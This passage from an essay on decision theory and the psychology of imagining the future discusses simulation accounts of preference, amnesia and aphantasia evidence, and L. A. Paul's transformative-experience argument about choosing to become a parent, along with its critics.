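Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich, Alan Leslie and a colleague used this result in the 1990s to test the simulation theory of other minds. They showed people what had happened in each condition and had them predict the ticket holders' asking prices, but people did not foresee the difference. The researchers argued that if people had run their own decision systems on the ticket holders' situation, those systems should have produced the same strange preference for a ticket one has picked. People seem instead to have used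 a theory of how buyers behave that left out this preference.

Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and colleagues defended simulation in 1995, partly because they had difficulty reproducing Langer's result. A more general defence is that the predictors started from the wrong inputs. Watching someone pick a ticket may not create the feeling of having picked it oneself, and a decision system will give the wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since one can blame any failed prediction on the inputs.

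The case also differs from the woman's because people were making predictions about strangers. In George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler's 1995 experiment on mugs, people made predictions about themselves. They imagined owning a mug and named the price at which they would sell it. When they received the mug shortly afterwards, they asked for more. They had not foreseen how much owning the mug would increase its value to them, even though they could see it and knew exactly what it was.

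These failures count most against the version of the account in which people discover their preferences by running their own decision systems. They fit Paul and colleagues' version better, because a self simulator that works from beliefs about oneself will miss whatever those beliefs leave out. But whichever way the woman simulates a life abroad, she may not foresee how attached she will become to it once she has it, and so may undervalue the good outcomes.

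### Amnesia and choices about later

All of this evidence concerns people who can imagine their futures, which some people with severe amnesia cannot do. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* describes a man known as KC, who lost his memory for personal events after widespread brain damage and also seemed unable to imagine his personal future. When a researcher asked another patient, HM, what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial".

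Donna Kwan and colleagues tested whether people must simulate an outcome to have a preference about it by offering KC choices between smaller sums now and larger sums later. KC could not imagine using the money or explain why he had chosen to wait. He still valued delayed money less the longer the delay, as other people do, and both his discount rate and his consistency were within the normal range. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* summarizes the group's findings as showing that decisions about the future are relatively intact in people who cannot imagine it in detail.

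KC's choices are strong evidence against the claim that every preference arises from a simulated response. They are also hard to reconcile with the claim that preferring one thing to another consists in responding more favourably to it when one imagines both. Even if, as a defender could say, KC was disposed to respond that way and would have done so had he been able to imagine, the disposition does not explain his choices, because it was never active when he made them.

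KC's results are consistent with the more modest claim that people use simulation for some choices. He could choose between sums of money if he still knew that more money is better and that getting it sooner is better, which he had probably learned long before his injury. Those rules would not help him choose between two unfamiliar lives, and his results do not show how he would have made that choice.

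Imagining the future can change a person's preferences. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* reports that people with amnesia and healthy people discounted delayed money similarly when they chose without prompting. When the researchers prompted them to imagine spending the later reward, the healthy people became more patient, but those with amnesia did not. However, Kwan and colleagues reported in 2015 that reminders of personal future events made some people with amnesia more patient too. Those people may have used general knowledge about their lives, such as that a birthday was coming, without picturing the occasion.

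Animal studies also complicate the result. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* (2025) notes that damage to the hippocampus makes rats discount delayed rewards more steeply. One possible reason rats differ from people is that a rat has to learn the delays from repeated experience, while an experimenter can tell a person that the money will arrive in a year. Memory damage could then interfere with the rat's choice without affecting its ability to imagine.

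The same uncertainty affects other tests on people. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from several decks and gradually learn which decks pay best. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that people with damage to the hippocampus never came to prefer the better decks, even when there was no pause between draws. Their skin responses still showed anticipation and reactions to wins and losses, but they did not turn these responses into a preference. They may have failed because they couldn't remember which deck had produced which result. The review notes that few formal tests of value-based choice have been done in such patients, probably because memory loss can always explain a difference. KC's results avoid this problem because a memory deficit is a poor explanation of his normal choices.

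### People who form no mental pictures

Some people have never been able to picture anything in their minds. The neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues named this condition aphantasia in 2015. Unlike KC, people with aphantasia generally know what has happened in their lives and can make plans, although many report remembering past events and imagining future ones in less detail.

Marcus Wicken, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson tested in 2021 whether mental images affect feelings. They had 22 people with aphantasia and 24 people with ordinary imagery read frightening stories in the dark, and measured their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat from fear. It rose in the people with imagery but hardly changed in those with aphantasia. When they saw frightening photographs instead, the two groups reacted similarly, so people with aphantasia could feel fear but seemed not to when they only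 read about a danger.

This supports the suggestion that the systems that produce feelings need something like a perception as input. It is also a problem for any version of the account in which all preferences come from those feelings. People with aphantasia choose careers, partners and places to live, and presumably they don't want to be attacked by a shark, even if a story about an attack doesn't make them sweat. However, skin conductance measures only one part of fear, so they may have felt something that it missed.

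L. A. Paul's wider category of prospective modelling does not require mental pictures, so it can include people with aphantasia. A woman with aphantasia might think through a week abroad as a series of facts: she finishes work at six, her colleagues take the train home, and nobody expects her anywhere until morning. She could then judge that she would dislike it, as a student judges a course from its syllabus, without feeling dismay as she thought about it. Aphantasia is therefore much stronger evidence against the need for mental pictures and the feelings they produce than against the need to think an outcome through.

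## Outcomes that imagination cannot value

The woman can picture an empty flat abroad because she has spent evenings alone. Suppose she is also deciding whether to have her first child. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people who have never been parents can't imagine what being one would be like for them. If Paul is right, people can't find the utilities of some of their most important outcomes by simulating them.

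### Paul's argument

Paul (2014), in *The Transformative Experience*, imagines a traveller in Thailand who can have ripe pineapple or ripe durian for breakfast. She likes pineapple but has never eaten durian, which some people love and others find repulsive. Being told that it is like eating vanilla ice cream beside a sewer doesn't tell her how she would respond. She can't choose the taste she prefers, because she can't assign a value to durian's. In most uncertain choices, people know how much they value each outcome but not which one they will get. The traveller knows that she will get durian if she orders it, but she doesn't know its utility.

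Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only from an experience of that kind. It is personally transformative if it changes what she values or her sense of who she is. Tasting durian would teach the traveller something but not change her values, so she would lose little by deciding with a coin toss. Having a first child is transformative in both ways, and Paul thinks a cochlear implant is too, for someone who was born deaf and has built a life in the Deaf community. Philosophers now use the term "transformative experiences" for experiences that are transformative in both ways.

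Her argument about the child has five premises.

1. To choose rationally, a person needs a value for each possible outcome of each act, as well as probabilities.
2. In a choice like this one, an outcome's value depends heavily on its subjective value, which is the value of what it is like to live it.
3. She finds the subjective value by imagining herself living the outcome.
4. She can't do this for a kind of experience she has never had.
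5. Having a first child is such an experience, because so much of it consists in her bond with one particular child, whose character she can't know in advance.

It follows that the woman can't rationally choose by comparing what the two lives would be like. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) argues that staying childless because of how one imagines parenthood is no more rational than having a child for that reason. The argument doesn't affect choices made for other reasons, such as a king's decision to have a child because he needs an heir.

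Nanay thinks that people make most important decisions by comparing imagined outcomes, but he accepted that these choices are different when Paul asked him about them on The Brains Blog. He replied that people deciding whether to have children have no idea what they will be like as parents, so their beliefs do not support what they imagine.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that the woman instead ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like, however it turns out. If she does, she can rationally have a child, and if she would rather not find out, she can rationally decline. Paul also suggests relying on general principles. A chess player who can't foresee every position that might follow from moving her queen can still follow sound rules about when to move it.

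Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, reports that the appeal to discovery won little support. Paul says the woman can't decide by money or her partner's wishes alone, because the unknown subjective value might outweigh them. But that value might equally outweigh her wish to discover. It is unclear what kind of value discovery has. If it lies in how discovering feels, she can't know it beforehand. If it lies in something else, such as a wider range of experience, it is one more value of the kind Paul considers insufficient. The proposal also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and emigrating to a very different culture, since both would be discoveries.

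### Putting the unknown utility into the states

Friedman (2015) points out in *Epistemically Transformative Experience* that the first premise requires more than decision theory does. Under the theory, people should act on the credences and utilities they have. If the woman strongly prefers to have a child and her preferences are consistent, the theory permits her to have one, wherever the preference came from.

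Friedman still thinks Paul has a point. Suppose an ice-cream maker launches two flavours called Abracadabra and Zoolander, and a customer prefers one knowing only the names. Something seems wrong with this preference, and the customer could form a better one after learning that one flavour was mint chocolate chip and the other Oreo. The woman wants this kind of informed preference, so it doesn't help her much to hear that decision theory would accept an uninformed one.

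Pettigrew grants that she needs utilities in order to deliberate, but denies that she must know them. She can treat an unknown utility as one more thing she is uncertain about. Each state then specifies how the world is and also how much she would value each outcome. Suppose she thinks parenthood would have a utility of either 0.9 or 0.1, with even odds, and gives a childless life 0.6. The expected utility of having a child is

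0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

so she should stay childless. Now she reads a survey of a large random sample from a population she belongs to, in which 70% of people gave being a parent a high utility and 30% gave it a low one. If she has no other evidence, she might adopt these figures as her credences. The expected utility rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and she should have a child. The two options are level when her credence in the high utility is 0.625.

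She doesn't have to know what either kind of parenthood would feel like. A utility of 0.9 measures only how she would rank parenthood against standard gambles if she knew what it was like. Pettigrew observes that hypotheses about her utility are ordinary empirical claims, so she can collect evidence for them.

Paul acknowledges this response but thinks it makes the decision "horrible in a different sense", because the woman has to consider every utility that parenthood might have. The range does matter. If she moves a credence of 0.05 from the utility of 0.1 to a disastrous −5, the expected utility of having a child falls from 0.66 to about 0.41. So she needs evidence of how bad the worst cases are and how common they are. But many calculations about health or money are also sensitive to poor evidence, and this sensitivity doesn't show that parenthood has no expected utility for her.

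As Villiger describes their view, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson treat transformative experiences as one instance of a wider problem, how to act rationally when one expects to become aware of new possibilities. The woman may suspect that parenthood would matter to her in ways she can't yet describe. She could handle this with something like the catch-all outcome for surprises abroad, though its utility would again be partly a guess. On this view, she also has some reason to prefer options that she can reverse once she knows more, but having a child can't be reversed.

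### Relying on other parents

To use Pettigrew's method, the woman must get her credences from other people's reports, since she has no experience of her own. Paul replies that this threatens the authenticity of her choice. She wants to decide from her own point of view, after reflecting on what she cares about, and a survey seems to replace that reflection with a statistic. Paul compares relying on the survey to obeying a moral code that one has not adopted as one's own, or a group whose values one mostly doesn't share.

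Pettigrew thinks the comparison fails. Someone who defers to a group uses the group's values in place of her own, whereas the woman reads the survey to find out what her own values would be. He argues that she would stop relying on the survey if she learned that the people in it had drastically different utilities from hers in every other area of life. If she were simply deferring to the majority, learning this would make no difference.

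In later replies, which Villiger summarizes, Paul accepted that testimony can sometimes make a choice rational but held that a choice made this way is usually inauthentic. She allows an exception when scientific evidence lets a person predict very accurately how good or bad the experience will be. For example, someone can rationally and authentically refuse heroin without having tried it, because its long-term effects are well established.

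The exception makes it harder to say why the survey is unacceptable. Friedman raises a similar difficulty with being mauled by a shark, which Paul agrees a person can rationally prefer to avoid. Someone who has never been mauled might conceivably enjoy it, but nobody takes that possibility seriously. Friedman asks why the woman should take more seriously the possibility that she might differ from other parents. A good answer is that parents' reports vary far more than those of people attacked by sharks. But that is a difference in the strength of the evidence, which would show up in the woman's credences. It doesn't explain why only the reports of shark attacks can support an authentic choice.

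Friedman also doubts that a choice must come from imagination to be authentic. If the woman has always badly wanted a child, a decision based on that wish seems to be her own, even if she has never imagined what a day of parenthood would be like. Paul's requirement does fit a case in which the woman feels no attraction to parenthood and has a child only because the average in a survey was high. She might well feel that somebody else had made the decision. A person can avoid this by treating the survey as evidence and then considering how she feels about what she has learned.

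### What resembles what

According to the fourth premise, the woman can't imagine a kind of experience she has never had, but experiences can be partly new. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that a transformative experience resembles others a person has had, which gives her partial knowledge of what it is like, often enough to assign credences to how desirable she would find it. Sharadin (2015) likewise argues that deciding in the ordinary way is rational if a person has reasonable expectations about the experience.

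Zimmerman and Ullman have modelled how such an inference could work. Someone at a market sees a small yellow fruit that he has never tried. He knows green, red and purple grapes, and has organized his knowledge of food as a tree, with kinds such as fruit and vegetables near the top and particular foods lower down. He has also learned which properties go together. Foods of the same shape often taste alike, whereas foods of the same colour may not, as green grapes and broccoli show. He then decides in three steps:

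1. From the fruit's shape, he infers where it probably belongs in the tree.
2. From its place in the tree, he infers how it probably tastes.
3. From how much he has liked similar tastes, he infers how much he will like it.

If he is 80% sure that it is a grape, which would have a utility of 0.8 for him, and thinks that an unfamiliar fruit would have a utility of 0.4 on average, its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. He can calculate this without imagining the taste.

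The model also allows for things that fit no existing branch. Durian might require a new one, and the man would then have to base his prediction on a higher level of the tree, where foods vary more. He can still give a positive or negative utility to trying something new, so Paul's value of discovery becomes one term in the sum. Parenthood is harder to place. It partly resembles looking after a niece, falling in love and losing sleep before an exam, but the model doesn't determine which similarities are relevant, or whether the parts would combine as they do in tea-flavoured jelly.

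When the psychologist Molly Crockett mentioned the experiment on novel foods, Paul agreed that people can imagine some new experiences by combining familiar parts, but said that having a child had not been like that for her. She also suggested that useful resemblances may be surprising, since someone who has inhaled a lot of sewage fumes at work may know more about durian than someone who has eaten many other fruits.

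It is hard to say which experiences count as a new kind. Another psychologist, Laurie Santos, objected that every cookie a person eats changes her slightly and so might be a small transformative experience. Paul answered that this depends on the context. She said that someone who has eaten chocolate chip cookies knows well enough what the next one will be like, even if it is extraordinarily good, but granted that the problem can return if the context or the stakes change. David Pizarro then asked why the relevant kind was "chocolate chip cookie" rather than "baked good in Connecticut". Paul replied that philosophers want to understand the structure of such choices rather than one person's situation, which leaves his question open. If context matters, whether having a first child is a new kind of experience for the woman depends on how much detail she needs, and she may be able to compare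 it with her present life without knowing fully what it is like.

According to Villiger, a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against the idea that imagination fails completely when an outcome is transformative. It gives less support to the idea that imagination is reliable, because people often predict their feelings about familiar outcomes poorly.

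### How much the experience matters

Even if the woman can't know the subjective value of parenthood, she can still choose rationally if that value couldn't change her decision. Reuter and Messerli (2018) illustrate this in *Transformative Decisions* with a woman called Mary, who considers three criteria. Her partner very much wants a child, and the couple's finances favour neither option.

| Criterion | Weight | Having a child | Not having a child |
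|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's wishes | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What it is like | 0.25 | unknown | unknown |
| Total from known criteria | | 0.575 | 0.175 |

Even if what it is like to have a child counted entirely against having one, the second total would rise by 0.25, to 0.425, which is still below 0.575. Mary can therefore rank her options without knowing the missing values. This is never possible if the unknown criterion has a weight above 0.5, because it could then outweigh all the others together.

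Reuter and Messerli asked 53 adults without children how they would decide whether to have one, to find out how much weight people give to the experience of parenthood. The participants rated the importance of six criteria from 0 to 10. Imagining what parenthood would feel like averaged 7.68, discussing it with a partner 8.66, cost 8.26 and consistency with other goals 7.85, though the differences between these four were not significant. When Reuter and Messerli converted each person's ratings into shares of the total, the experience of parenthood received only 17% of the weight. They then considered every combination of the other five criteria favouring or opposing having a child, and calculated that people could choose rationally in about 65% of them.

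The 17% is less informative than it looks, because six criteria rated about equally important would each get about a sixth of the weight, or 16.7%. If someone gave imagined experience the top rating of 10, its weight could reach 0.5 only if the other five criteria got no more than 10 points in total. Two of the six criteria, discussing the matter with a partner and reading about having a baby, are also ways of gathering information, some of which might be about what parenthood is like.

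Their calculation also limits how much the unknown value can matter, because every criterion is scored between 0 and 1. Paul claims that the experience might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. Mary's table rules this out, since even the worst possible experience could change the total by no more than 0.25. Villiger has defended Paul on this point, while other philosophers reply that most people care about much besides how their lives feel. Antti Kauppinen thinks people should choose something objectively valuable that builds on their past efforts and fits their commitments.

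Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021) offer another explanation of the ratings in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*. People give little weight to things they find hard to judge, even if those things matter to them. An inexperienced buyer who can't assess a diamond's clarity may choose by size, although he would care about clarity if he could recognize it. Similarly, people may set aside what parenthood is like because they know they can't judge it.

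They repeated the survey with 100 adults without children and found the same order of criteria. They then asked participants to imagine a machine that would let them spend 24 hours in their future as a parent and come back with vivid memories of it. Seventy-six per cent said they would use it, and 91% of these said they would pay. The median price was $150, and the mean was $137,450 because a few people offered very large sums. Among those who wanted children but were unsure, 96% said they would take the trip, compared with 47% of those who were certain they didn't want any.

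The result is good evidence that people care about what parenthood is like, and most of those who accepted said they wanted to find this out. But the result doesn't show that the experience outweighs their other reasons. Some may have been curious about time travel, and people who are undecided have a reason to want any information that might help. Chituc and colleagues suggested also making the offer to parents considering a second child. These parents should be less interested if people want the trip in order to learn what parenthood is like.

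An expected-utility calculation can explain the pattern without treating the value of parenthood as undefined. Suppose again that parenthood has a utility of either 0.9 or 0.1, with even odds, and that a childless life has a utility of 0.6. Without the trip, the woman's best choice is to stay childless, which gives her 0.6. If she could learn from the trip which utility is right, she would have a child if it is 0.9 and stay childless if it is 0.1, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. The trip is therefore worth 0.15 to her. It would be worth nothing if she were already certain that she would not enjoy being a parent. So the people who offered to pay may have been treating parenthood's utility as uncertain but learnable, as Pettigrew recommends.

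### When the choice changes the chooser

The woman would still face a problem even if she could imagine parenthood perfectly. In Paul's example, a person does not want children and regards being childless as part of who she is. Suppose all the evidence indicates that, if she became a parent, she would consider her new life far better than her present one. If she counts the values of this future parent, she should have a child. But she would then be overriding what she cares about now in favour of the values of someone who will exist only if she makes that choice.

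Havi Carel, Ian James Kidd and Pettigrew note that people with serious conditions such as paraplegia or kidney failure consistently rate their own wellbeing higher than healthy people imagining the same condition do. The healthy people may have imagined the illness inaccurately, or the patients may have come to value different things. Someone deciding about a risky treatment should correct her forecast if the first explanation is right. If the second is right, she also has to decide whether to use her current values or those she might come to hold.

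Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* draws a similar distinction between preferences that change because people learn something about the world and those that change at a more fundamental level. The woman has good reason to trust a future self who has merely learned more, but it is less obvious that she should adopt the judgement of one who has acquired new values.

Pettigrew suggests that she can count both. For each outcome, she finds how much every self she would have in that outcome values it, multiplies these values by weights, and adds up the products. Suppose Paul's childless person gives parenthood a utility of 0.3 and a childless life 0.7. She expects to give parenthood 0.9 if she has a child, and to go on giving childlessness 0.7 if she doesn't. To keep things simple, let there be one present self with weight *β* and one future self with weight 1 − *β*. Then

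- having a child is worth 0.3*β* + 0.9(1 − *β*)
- staying childless is worth 0.7*β* + 0.7(1 − *β*) = 0.7

| Weight of present self | Having a child | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

She should have a child if the weight of her present self is below one third. Pettigrew regards this as a framework for posing the question, because it doesn't tell her which weights are reasonable. One idea is to give less weight to selves whose values are further from her present ones. When deciding how to vote, someone with left-wing views could then largely ignore the conservative she might become. But the same rule would let the childless person dismiss the parent only because the parent's values are different, so she would be judging all other values by her present ones. She might try to set the weights by asking which values she would like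 to have, but her answer may also change when she becomes a parent.

Giving future selves a lot of weight has a drawback too. Suppose a pill would make the woman delighted with the lonely return from abroad. If her delighted future self values that outcome at 0.9 and gets most of the weight, returning with the pill becomes one of her best options. Most people would object that the pill only changes the standard by which she judges her life. Parents might object that comparing the pill to parenthood is unfair, because they came to value family life by living it. To take this difference into account, the woman would need a rule about which ways of acquiring values count, and weights based only on time or similarity don't provide one.

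The sum also requires all the utilities to be in the same unit. If the woman halved all the utilities of her future self as a parent, that self would still have the same preferences, but the 0.9 would become 0.45 and the last row of the table would give 0.42 for having a child. She had the same difficulty comparing her feelings with her brother's. It is harder to dismiss here than for an ordinary future self, because parenthood is supposed to change her deeply.

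### Outcomes that nobody imagines from the inside

Parenthood is hard to imagine because the woman has not experienced it yet. She also has preferences about things she will never experience, such as wanting her parents to have good care even if she dies before them. The philosopher Derek Parfit described meeting a seriously ill stranger on a train. He hopes that she will recover, but they never meet again, and he never learns what became of her. He still prefers that she recover, though his own life would feel the same whether or not she did.

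In Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, a person can choose whether to connect to an experience machine. She would float in a tank while electrodes made her believe that she was writing a great novel or spending time with friends. She could have any life she liked, and once connected she would not know it was unreal. If she cared only about the quality of her experience, she ought to connect whenever the machine offered something better than her present life. Nozick expected many people to refuse, because they want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

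Some people may instead refuse because they distrust the machine or are reluctant to leave the life they know. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by asking people to imagine that their present lives were already simulated, and many said they would stay connected. This weakens the argument that nearly everyone puts reality first. It doesn't affect the narrower claim that some people care whether their friends exist, and that this preference can't come from predicting how the two lives would feel.

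A simulationist can reply that a person's present response is what matters. The woman can recoil when she imagines the tank from the outside, with her body floating in it and nobody really talking to her. She responds this way while deciding, so it doesn't matter that she would be content once connected. She can also feel distress today when she imagines her parents alone after her death. Vogt's affective feedback already allows for such responses.

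The reply works for the machine and for many outcomes after death. It also weakens Paul's argument a little, because the woman can respond now to facts about parenthood, such as that somebody would depend on her for twenty years, without knowing what the bond with her child would feel like. But she also cares about that bond, and she cannot learn how it would feel by responding to facts now. Accepting the reply also means giving up the idea that people value an outcome by previewing what it would be like to live through it. Instead, they respond to a description of the world, and they can do this only if they already care about something in the description, such as whether their friends are real.

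Present responses are a poor guide to utility when numbers matter. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman suggested that people in all three groups pictured something like a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and answered according to how that image made them feel. If the strength of that feeling were the utility, saving a hundred times as many birds would be worth only about a tenth more. Yet most people who could save either 2,000 or 200,000 birds at the same cost would choose to save 200,000 without hesitation.

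They can reach this preference by reasoning, as Nanay's shopper does when deciding that one packet of 56 cookies is worth a cent more than two packets containing 54 in total. A person who pictured both purchases would probably notice no difference. A simulationist could answer that imagining a cookie first gave the shopper a reason to want any, and that the shopper then used arithmetic to extend this value to 56. That may be true, and a similar explanation would cover how someone moved by one oiled bird comes to care about 200,000. But the preference between the packets then comes from a simulated response together with a calculation, and no simulated response to the two packets would have produced it.
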